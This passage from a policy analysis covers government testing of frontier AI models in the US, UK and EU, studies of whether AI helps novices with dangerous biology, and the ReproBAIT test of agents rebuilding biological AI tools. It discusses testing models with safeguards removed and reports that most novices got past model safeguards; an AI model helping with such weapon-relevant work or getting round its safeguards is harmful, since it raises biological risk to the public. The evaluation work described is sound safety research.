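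Section 3 does not authorise officials to create any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models, but it does not remove powers they have under other laws. Bloomberg reported that earlier in 2026 the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *Check Before Launch*, by the think tank Third Way, calls a standing government veto over releases the status quo. That may be too strong, because a veto that depends on pressure is less certain than one written into law. Still, a company that depends on the government's goodwill may find it hard to decline a voluntary test.

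### Can one agency set the standard and apply it?

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that the order lets the NSA's director write a secret standard and then judge models against it. An error in the standard could go unnoticed because outside experts would be unable to catch it. For instance, the benchmark's tasks might be so easy that too many models are covered, or a dangerous model might pass because the testers gave it poor tools. A developer would see only the decision, or whatever part of the assessment the government chose to share.

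Under the proposal, the Department of Defense would choose qualified federally funded research and development centres to act as outside assessors, while cleared federal agencies would keep the final decision. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, are independent organisations that work for a government sponsor on long contracts. The proposal is modelled on FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud computing services, in which outside assessors examine a service and officials decide whether to authorise it.

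These centres have the security-cleared staff and secure buildings that classified tests require. Their agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers and have no stake in whether a model is covered. The Federation of American Scientists argued in an earlier proposal, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, that such centres combine the flexibility of a private organisation with the purpose of a public one.

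The Federation of American Scientists admits that the remedy takes time and resources because it adds another assessor, but considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts, staff and facilities. This addresses the concern about money better than the one about time, since a second assessment of each model would have to fit into a period of at most 30 days, which the NSA may need for its own tests. It would be easier for the centres to check the benchmark itself once, and again whenever the agencies change it. They could review a sample of individual decisions afterwards.

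The centres are independent of AI developers, but several depend on the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA. If one of those centres told the NSA that its benchmark was poor, it would be criticising part of its main customer. Such an assessor is still better than no outside check, and one with another sponsor, such as the Department of Energy, would partly solve the problem.

Critics also object to the secrecy. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, an essay in the online publication Tech Policy Press, argues that giving the work to an intelligence agency undermines trust in America and abroad because the public cannot learn what the evaluations conclude. Research centres with security clearances might make the decisions more accurate, but they would not make them any more visible to the public.

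Some secrecy is reasonable, for the same reason that AISI keeps its own methods confidential and because published results could tell attackers which model to use. But not every finding would help attackers. The letter from the office of Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, welcomed the NSA's expertise and also asked the White House to let CAISI keep working and publish where possible. Budd cited CAISI's published work on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, work that businesses could use when deciding what to install. A sensible policy would keep the test tasks and the worst results secret, but publish the general method and enough about each decision to show that it was based on evidence.

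### What a developer agrees to

By May 2026, CAISI had agreements with five developers, but not with Meta. MeriTalk reports that CAISI had renegotiated the two oldest, with Anthropic and OpenAI, to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In June, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that the White House was pressing Meta to submit its models for review as the others did.

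Under the agreements, according to NIST, CAISI can also assess models after release and do joint research with the companies, and the two sides share information that may lead developers to improve their products voluntarily. Testing after release matters because users find new ways to use a model and build better software around it.

The most sensitive term is whether CAISI receives a model with its safeguards removed. This is the most dangerous form of the product, because anyone who stole it would have no safeguards to get around. A government that wants this kind of access has to show that it can protect what it receives. Executive Order 14409 accordingly makes access to covered models subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and the risk of insiders leaking or misusing the model.

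Officials need test results for a model both with and without its safeguards. In an invented example, a model without safeguards gives good help with a dangerous task in 60 of 100 attempts, and the public version does so in 3 of 100. The first result shows how much depends on the safeguards, because a determined person who broke them might get that help. The second shows how well the safeguards held against that set of attempts, which officials need to know to judge how dangerous the product is in an ordinary customer's hands. The terms should therefore give testers both versions, and the public one should arrive late enough to be the version people will use.

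Companies that agree to voluntary testing get free testing from people who may know things about threats that the companies don't, as Anthropic did from NNSA. They also benefit from a good relationship with the government. But a company can leave a voluntary arrangement, or offer testers less time and a less complete model. Testers who might lose access by publishing an embarrassing result also have a reason to soften their findings, which would be hard for an outsider to detect.

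### Which government tests first

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the United States had reviewed them. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story carried in the Deccan Chronicle, attributes Politico's report to a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, added that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, and that a British official had confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The White House did not publish the request, but there is little reason to doubt that it was made, since officials on both sides confirmed it.

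Anthropic seemed to have complied. It had made its model Mythos 5.1 available only to a set of American organisations, and de Zoete acknowledged that AISI did not have it. Anthropic's announcement said the company was working with the American government to widen access to partners at home and abroad.

The official who spoke to Politico gave two reasons: the White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, and the developers were American. The first reason is a serious one when a model is good at hacking. Each additional organisation that holds such a model increases the risk of theft, and a government that has it early can repair its own systems first. But Britain has systems to repair too, and if the model leaks or a rival soon matches it, a delay in AISI's access will have left Britain less time to repair them.

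The request would also have caused delays. If the American review took the full 30 days and AISI then needed four weeks for its first two tiers of tests, the two together would take about 58 days. Few developers would hold a product back for that long, so AISI would more likely test it late or not at all. The two governments could avoid this by testing at the same time, as they did with o1 in 2024.

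Biological testing would probably have suffered most, because the American order concentrates on cyber, while AISI has a large programme of biological tests and the money to run it. Holding a model back from AISI for a cyber review therefore risks losing the better-funded biological review. Nothing in the reported reasons suggests the White House had this in mind.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its request, so American companies could again share models with AISI before release. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, relayed this without immediate comment from Trump's representatives or the two companies. The reversal restored permission to share but gave AISI no right to any model, and the White House could make the same request again.

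Countries could settle such matters through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, a group of government testing bodies that first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members included Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the European Union. It has no power over developers or its own members. It mainly helps make results comparable, so that a score from Singapore means the same as a score from London. According to NIST, it has published a list of key practices and open questions in measurement. In its first exercise, the British, American and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1. Access was easy because anyone could download the model. The network would be more valuable if its members agreed on how to share closed models, or at least on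 which of them would test for which hazard, since most lack the resources to test for everything.

### What governments can compel

No US federal law requires a company to have an AI model's risks evaluated before release. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, points this out in support of the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, model legislation it published on 4 December 2026. The bill would require independent safety tests and ban the most dangerous systems.

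Congress has considered milder measures. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would put CAISI into law and authorise money for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Putting the centre into law would make it harder for a future administration to close or reshape, but would not in itself require anyone to submit models for testing.

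A legal duty to submit models for testing may also be weak if the tester is slow. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this criticism of a proposal for mandatory evaluation by CAISI before release. CAISI could not block a model under the proposal, and a developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's capacity to evaluate every new frontier model on time, which it might lack with a budget of about $15 million a year.

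Advocates of compulsory testing disagree about who should do it. Third Way would accept either CAISI or a new kind of private auditor, the independent verification organisation, which appears in draft bills from Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are only about five frontier developers, and thinks that with so few, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. This seems right for now. An auditor with five possible customers would be under strong pressure not to offend any of them, and private auditors would need clearances to use secret information, while the government's access to that information is the best reason for it to do the testing. The case for private auditors will be stronger if the number of developers grows well beyond what a public body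 can handle.

The administration has so far preferred voluntary commitments to laws. On 29 September 2026, companies signed a set of these commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with Trump. Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know what standards to apply. An audit of internal controls can establish whether a company follows its own procedures, but a company could follow them perfectly and still not know that its model helps people with a dangerous biological task. The accord therefore usefully supplements government testing of models but cannot replace it.

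Britain has discussed an AI law for years. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the government would legislate to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body. Two years later AISI was still part of a ministry and had no legal powers of its own. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for an AI bill. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told another committee that nations must agree on the principle that humans always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a British bill.

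A statute could secure AISI's existence and independence, which would protect it from a minister who disliked its findings. Separately, it could give AISI the power to demand a model, with a penalty for refusal. The usual argument against that power is that companies now give AISI more than a law would require, including early versions and conversations with their own researchers, and might provide only the legal minimum if their lawyers took over. This argument has some merit, but goodwill did not get AISI access to Mythos 5.1. A British law might not have done so either, since Anthropic would then have faced a legal duty in Britain and a request from its own government in America. Parliament could require tests as a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would give AISI some leverage before a British release but none over a model that a company kept in America.

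The European Union has gone furthest. Under the AI Act, the AI Office can request access to a general-purpose model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can do this to check whether a developer is obeying the law when the documents it requested are not enough, or to investigate serious risks, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can then ask the developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict or withdraw the model. A company that refuses access can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers.

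Even so, the Act does not require developers to get official approval before they release a model. Developers of the largest models must evaluate and reduce serious risks, and they do most of that testing themselves or pay for it. The AI Office can run its own evaluations when it has a reason to. Because the law applies to models on the European market, a company can also release a model elsewhere first. The Office is therefore better placed to obtain a model that has already caused concern than to be the first to discover the problem. To find problems first, it would need early access to most new models and a large staff of its own to test them routinely, as AISI has.

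## Testing whether models help people do dangerous biology

Most public information about government testing of AI in biology comes from AISI, mainly from its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The report covers models released up to October 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. AISI tested the models' knowledge and writing and, to a smaller extent, what people could do in a laboratory with their help. The models did very well on knowledge and writing, but the evidence on laboratory work, which matters most for making an actual weapon, is thin and partly contradictory.

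### Knowledge, protocols and troubleshooting

AISI's question sets give the longest record. In biology, models scored about 40 per cent below the experts in 2022. A model first outscored the experts in early 2024, and by 2025 the best models were getting about 61 per cent of the marks, 60 per cent higher than the experts' score of 38 per cent. Models' performance in chemistry lagged behind biology but was catching up quickly.

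AISI's questions are open-ended, which makes the scores more informative than multiple-choice results would be. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026), a biochemist at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that plenty of people who could not name the capital of Laos would pick Vientiane from a list that also offered London, Paris and Rome. Batalis thinks readers of AI tests should always ask what the testers measured and what claims the measurement supports.

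Writing a protocol is harder for a model than answering an open-ended question, because it must combine many answers in a workable order. Models first wrote protocols rated feasible on AISI's ten-point scale in late 2024. They write a protocol in seconds, while a human expert needs several hours. AISI's laboratory check of selected protocols shows that a highly rated protocol can be good, but it doesn't show how often high ratings are wrong.

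The same models did worse at a related design task. AISI gave AI agents web search and specialist software and asked them to design a piece of DNA. The agents could find the parts in public databases from a general instruction but struggled to combine them into a complete design. This weakness mattered when novices relied on models for similar work.

Troubleshooting, or working out why an experiment has failed, is closer to laboratory practice. Beginners make mistakes that they cannot identify from a protocol. On AISI's troubleshooting questions, experts scored 44 per cent in biology and 38 per cent in chemistry. A model first beat the experts in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model AISI tested beat them. The best model scored roughly 83 per cent in biology, almost 90 per cent above the experts' score. Questions with photographs, of the kind a confused beginner might take, were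 harder for the models. Their answers to these were far worse than a doctoral student's advice until mid-2025, when models passed the experts on these questions too.

Models have done worse on other tests. OpenAI reported in 2026 that GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8 per cent on ProtocolQA, while experts scored 54 per cent. The two results may differ simply because the questions do. Batalis points out that a model's ability to find an error planted in a published protocol is not direct evidence that it can help someone whose experiment has failed. Neither test includes a person working in a laboratory, who has to notice the problem, describe it properly and act on the model's advice.

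### What 4.7 times the odds means

AISI did test people on writing protocols, in the virology study that found the odds of success with AI were 4.7 times those of the internet group (interval 2.8 to 7.9). The success rate this implies depends on the internet group's own rate. If that rate were 10 per cent, an invented figure, the group's odds would be 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 0.111. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 0.522 with AI, which is a success rate of 0.522 ÷ 1.522, or about 34 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for a starting rate of 40 per cent, which is also invented.

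| Success with the internet alone | Odds | Odds × 4.7 | Success with AI | Success with AI at 2.8 and 7.9 times the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.522 | 34% | 24% and 47% |
| 40% | 0.667 | 3.133 | 76% | 65% and 84% |

An official would have reason to respond differently to the two cases. In the first, AI more than triples the number of people who succeed, but most people who use it still fail. In the second, AI makes success likely, but a large minority could already succeed without it, so removing it would leave much of the problem in place. AISI reported the odds without the success rates behind them. Until the real starting rate is known, the figure of 4.7 shows only that AI helped more than a little.

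The figure is also easy to misreport. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that AI made a non-expert "almost five times more likely" to succeed. That would be roughly right if almost nobody in the internet group succeeded, but impossible if more than about 21 per cent did, because 4.7 times that rate is more than 100 per cent.

A later study of novices, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), did publish its baseline. It tested 57 people at computers, with no laboratory work. Ten had no scientific or technical background and answered written questions over two months. The other 47 had technical training and did programming tasks. Participants with mid-2025 models had 4.16 times the odds of a correct answer, and accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. The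 paper describes this as "4.16× more accurate", which confuses odds with accuracy, since accuracy was only about three and a half times as high.

Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed. On a test of practical virology, novices with AI scored 28 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for experts and 5 per cent for novices with the internet but no AI. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time, so the comparison probably overstates how well the novices did relative to the experts.

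The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On one molecular biology test, AI alone scored 49 per cent and novices with AI scored 25 per cent. Some novices presumably rejected good advice or asked for it badly. A model's high score on its own may therefore overstate how much it would help a beginner, although beginners may improve with practice.

On one long virology task, AI gave novices no advantage. Those with it scored 53 per cent, and those without it scored 58 per cent. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper on which the task was based, and they suspect that participants therefore only had to read the paper instead of searching for information. This explanation is plausible but not certain, since some models refused parts of the task and the researchers had accidentally left out a section of the instructions. If it is right, the performance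 of internet users who already know what to read is much harder for AI to improve on.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by the research non-profit Active Site, reports the largest published test of whether AI helps novices with physical laboratory work. The test ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory biology experience, although half were studying a biological science. Each could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions.

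The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous requests switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI before learning which group they were in.

Both groups used low-risk materials to attempt five tasks that together simulated the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no teacher or protocol. They had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

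The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | With AI | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
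| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Cell growing came closest to significance. If AI had no effect, a gap in its favour at least that large would arise by chance about 6 times in 100, and researchers usually want fewer than 5. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was significant, at 80 per cent against 63 per cent. Leaving people out after random assignment can bias a comparison, but the two groups lost almost equal numbers, so this result deserves some weight. AI users also finished the task about six days sooner.

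Because so few people completed the harder tasks, the researchers combined the evidence from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also split four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, the share of people who completed the step was larger in the AI group than in the comparison group. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, but the trial did not establish one.

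The researchers chose the size of the trial assuming that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The actual baseline was about 6 per cent, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. It had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

The trial is better evidence against a very large effect. If AI had multiplied the odds of completing the core tasks by 4.7, as it did for writing protocols in AISI's study, about 25 per cent of the AI group, or 19 people, would have succeeded. Only four did. AI evidently helped less with carrying out the work than with writing protocols, at least for beginners using the models of mid-2025.

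The trial's result surprised the specialists. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with excellent forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* According to the trial paper, the forecasts were 12 per cent for the internet group and 27 per cent for the AI group. One of the trial's co-authors says, in an account published by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat.

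### Why AI did not help more

The participants might have failed because they lacked the manual skill to follow good advice, or because the advice was bad. At first, the DNA assembly task seemed to suggest that they lacked the skill. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials and 56 requested the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. The other 44 who requested the right materials seemed to have failed at the lab work.

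In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many of the 56 participants had requested several items, only some of which were right. In their last attempt, 27 people used a wrong combination, and another four used an unsuitable method. Of the 29 who could have succeeded at the hands-on work, 12 did. The success rate at the bench was therefore as high as 41 per cent, compared with the 21 per cent implied by the original count.

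The models often gave wrong advice about these choices, which participants made at a computer before any physical work began. This is the stage where one would expect an AI model to be most useful. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They conclude that the low uplift "may be partly attributable to model mistakes" and expect that trials with newer models could find more uplift.

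The reanalysis makes the trial much weaker evidence that poor manual skill will keep novices from succeeding. It is uncertain how much better the novices would have done with good advice. If all 60 people who requested materials had made the right choices, and 41 per cent of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 (32 per cent) would have completed the task, compared with 18 per cent of the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, because the 29 who chose correctly may also have been the more careful workers. The gain would also be on only one of the three core tasks.

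Some participants in the AI group made poor use of the models, and 40 per cent never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone do a task teaches more than reading about it. Between weeks two and eight, the AI group came to think less of the models' help, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

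### AISI's own laboratory studies

In its December 2025 report, AISI wrote that in its internal studies novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have an AI model. (A wet lab is for work with physical samples rather than computer models.) AISI published no success rates or comparison-group results with this statement, so it shows that novices with AI can succeed but not how much the AI contributed. The statement is consistent with the Active Site trial, in which four novices with AI succeeded at all the core tasks, as did five without it.

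AISI also found that novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. Active Site found no such relationship in its cell-growing task, the only one with enough successes to examine. The relationship AISI found may have little to do with the model's advice, since motivated participants are likely both to ask more questions and to work more carefully.

The government may know more than it has published. AISI said in 2025 that it aimed to release more of its laboratory results. Its chemistry and biology team shares findings directly with AI companies, British officials and allied governments, according to AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (October 2026). An official with access to the internal studies should first ask for the comparison group's results.

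*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government lab, in which employees who had never worked in a wet lab attempted a routine task with either an AI model or the internet alone. The AI users did somewhat better, but with only ten participants the difference could easily have been chance. The pilot was more useful for showing that a national laboratory can run this kind of trial with its own staff, though the researchers warn that such studies can take months to plan and run.

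### The dispute over tacit knowledge

These results bear on an older argument about *tacit knowledge*, the skill and judgement that people gain through practice and struggle to put into words. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* argues that AI makes a big difference if the hard part of making a biological weapon is finding information, but can help less, at least for now, if the hard part is physical work that depends on feel and years of practice.

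Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, object that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They and their SecureBio colleagues estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it. Learning to carry out a whole protocol reliably, or to recognise common failures, takes weeks to months. Only learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. In their view, the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, so inexperience is a weak barrier for officials to rely on to protect the public.

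Jia and colleagues cite the 131,500 biology degrees that American institutions awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 students, some still at school, who enter an annual engineering biology competition, as evidence that the basic skills are attainable. But most of those people had teachers, and a lone attacker might not. The Active Site trial is better evidence because its participants had no teachers. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because scientists usually learn it from a mentor.

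The same trial also provides evidence for the other side. Only 12 per cent of the internet group and 18 per cent of the AI group completed the virus task. The researchers also made the work easier than it would be for an attacker by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some of the tasks and never asking anyone to combine the steps into one continuous project. The five people who completed the core tasks without AI showed real skill, but their success does not show that one novice in fifteen could make a dangerous virus.

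Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND take the argument against tacit knowledge as a safeguard furthest. In a December 2025 RAND paper, they contend that tacit knowledge can be broken down into separate abilities, each of which an AI model might be able to explain, and that safety assessments that rely on it create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian extremist who managed complicated chemical work to build a bomb. The case shows that a determined amateur can sometimes succeed. But it comes from chemistry, where the materials are not alive, and a single success doesn't show how many others tried and failed.

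Both sides accept that expert judgement is hard to acquire, but they disagree about whether a dangerous project needs it. The public evidence cannot settle this, because a convincing answer would have to describe the easiest route to a weapon. Government specialists could settle it in private, which is a good reason to have them choose the laboratory tasks for future trials.

### Why the studies disagree

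Researchers have used different tasks, models and participants to measure how much AI helps people with biology. The table compares six studies, each with a control group that could use only the internet.

| Study | Participants | Task | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students | Planning on paper | GPT-4 | Small gains, not significant |
| AISI | Non-experts | Writing a protocol | 2025 or earlier | 4.7 times the odds |
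| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Questions and programming | Mid-2025 | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% |
| Active Site | 153 novices | Laboratory work | Mid-2025 | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |
| Los Alamos pilot | 10 novices | Laboratory work | 2025 or earlier | Somewhat better, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 33 biologists with doctorates | Planning on paper | Claude Mythos Preview | Average score of 0.64 with AI, 0.37 without |

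The type of task seems to matter most. AI helped novices much more in the computer-based study than in the Active Site trial, and better AI cannot explain the difference because both groups used nearly the same models at about the same time. The reanalysis suggests that wrong advice partly explains it, but people who got good advice still had to carry out the lab work.

How recent the model is probably matters too. In OpenAI's test, GPT-4 raised experts' accuracy by only 0.88 points on a ten-point scale. Two years later, Anthropic found a large and significant gain among trained biologists using Claude Mythos Preview, although reviewers judged none of the plans fully workable. The two companies used different tasks and marking schemes, so these results only suggest that newer models help more.

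Safeguards further complicate the comparison. In RAND's early study, participants used public versions of the models and lost time to refusals, while OpenAI gave its participants a research version that refused less. A null result with a public model may be due as much to its safeguards as to limits in its knowledge. By 2025, safeguards were less of an obstacle for the novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues. About 90 per cent of those with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them.

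Experienced biologists may gain more than novices from using AI in a laboratory, but there appears to be no published trial showing this. They already have the manual skills and can recognise some of the bad advice that misled the Active Site participants. They are also closer to being able to do harm. But models can still mislead trained biologists. In a 2025 study by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, those who used AI to assess an unfamiliar biological threat did slightly worse than those who did not, partly because the models made false statements. METR warns that trials with experts will be harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit, success at original research is hard to define and the work needs closer supervision.

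### Keeping up with new models

Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site team was running its trial, which took four people more than a year to set up and run. No developer will hold back a product for that long. METR's account proposes a large trial about every six months, which would test several models together and show whether people are still interpreting the quicker tests used at each release correctly. In the meantime, a company could release a model based on the quick tests and tighten its safeguards if the next trial produced worrying results. This is reasonable for a model that a company keeps on its own computers, but not for an open-weight model, which nobody can recall after release.

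Money is a smaller obstacle to these trials than it looks. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a well-known set of biology questions. One such trial would take about 2 per cent of AISI's annual funding, but about an eighth of CAISI's in fiscal 2026. According to METR, the scarcest resource is people who can organise the work. A government with a permanent team would not have to assemble a new one for each trial.

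Nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real danger. They may overestimate it because Active Site provided materials and a place to work, which an attacker would have to find. They may underestimate it because an attacker could practise for longer than eight weeks, study at home, which the trial forbade, or wait for someone to build better software around the models.

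The newest published tests from developers concern trained researchers more than novices. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw laboratory data, because everyday work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images that published papers tend to leave out. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes other tests that OpenAI used. In one, the model had to predict the outcomes of 21 experiments that seven academics had done but not yet published, so it could not have learned the answers from the internet. In another, by the firm Sequitur Research, the model tried to carry out laboratory work in a simulation. These tests are harder and more realistic than the question sets of 2023, but they measure models working alone, so they provide little evidence of what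 a person could do with a model's help.

Automation may eventually make the argument about manual skill less important. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment and run the equipment. People still had to build the laboratory, prepare and replenish its supplies, and step in after some equipment failures, but the person requesting an experiment does not need those skills. The researchers did not measure how much such a system would help a novice, but a trial like Active Site's could.

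## Testing whether AI agents can rebuild specialised biological software

The *ReproBAIT* experiment is the most direct published case of a state laboratory testing general AI models to learn about another technology. AISI and SecureBio wanted to know whether the makers of biological AI tools can still control who has them, rather than how much biology the models knew.

### What developers withhold, and from whom

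A biological AI tool is an AI model trained on biological data to predict or design things such as the shape of a protein or the structure of a possible drug. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* lists 1,196 of them released since September 2024, in nine categories. About one in five is adapted from an earlier model.

Developers can release or withhold three parts of a tool separately. The code sets out how the model works and how to train it, the training data are what it learns from, and the weights are the numbers that training produces. Someone with the code and weights can run the finished model without training it. Carter and Butchello (2026) point out in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, that a skilled user with enough computing power can train an equivalent model from the code and data alone.

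Managed access means giving a tool only to vetted users. A developer can also keep the model on its own computers and let people send it requests, so it can watch for unusual use and keep safeguards in place. Google DeepMind combines the two for AlphaFold 3, the successor to AlphaFold 2. Anyone can use a version online, but people who want the weights must show an academic or other non-commercial affiliation.

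Carter and Butchello propose four levels of risk, based mainly on how far someone could misuse the tool.

| Risk level | Example | Who can download the full model | Who can use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Broad protein or genome model that nobody has validated by experiment | Identified users with a suitable affiliation | Anyone |
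| 3, medium | Designs variants of one virus used in gene therapy | Identified users with a reason to use it | Identified users with a suitable affiliation |
| 4, high | Trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Identified users with a specific project that needs it | Identified users with a reason to use it |

The developer might need only an institutional email address to check an affiliation. A user who has to give a reason might also show government identification and a record of scientific publications. The developer would check a specific project by looking at grant documents or contacting a colleague who knows the plans. Users with hosted access get lighter checks because the developer can still see what they do.

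The framework is sensible but would be hard to run. A university group with high staff turnover may struggle to keep checking users for years, and the checks favour researchers at rich, established institutions. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, is designing managed access for its own pandemic preparedness system and describes fair access for responsible users worldwide as a key challenge. There is also no established way to decide which level a tool belongs to.

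Managed access relies on people who fail the checks being unable to get the same capability elsewhere. But most scientific journals expect authors to share their data and tools, and developers who negotiate an exception still publish a description of their method. *ReproBAIT* tested whether an AI agent could rebuild the software from such a description.

### What the agents rebuilt

Muthupandiyan and colleagues chose three tools of different complexity. ProteinMPNN takes the shape of a protein's backbone and generates an amino acid sequence that should fold into it. RFdiffusion3 designs new protein structures that fit around other molecules. The third tool, which the researchers leave unnamed for commercial reasons, designs small drug-like molecules. Its developers have published a paper about it but have not released the code or weights. The researchers used ProteinMPNN and RFdiffusion3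 as stand-ins for closed tools because both are free to download, so rebuilding them gives nobody a new capability.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T. They had no internet access. For half of their attempts they received the full paper describing the tool, and for the other half only its abstract. The researchers also gave them the training data and a way to measure their progress. Each agent had three attempts at each tool under each condition, for a total of 72.

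A separate computer held the test data to make cheating harder. It scored each rebuilt tool on one measure from the original publication, as a percentage of the original tool's score. For example, the original ProteinMPNN correctly predicts 50.9 per cent of the amino acids in the test proteins, so a copy that predicts 57.3 per cent scores 112.5. Random guessing would score about 10 on this measure rather than zero, because it would be right about 5 per cent of the time.

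The table gives average scores for two of the tools. Attempts at RFdiffusion3 varied so much that the best of each agent's six is more informative than the average.

| Agent | ProteinMPNN, abstract | ProteinMPNN, full paper | Closed tool, abstract | Closed tool, full paper | RFdiffusion3, best attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101.0 | 109.5 | 101.6 | 100.7 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.1 | 90.5 | 100.8 | 99.5 | None counted |
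| Kimi K3 | 87.1 | 92.0 | 100.7 | 99.2 | 0 |
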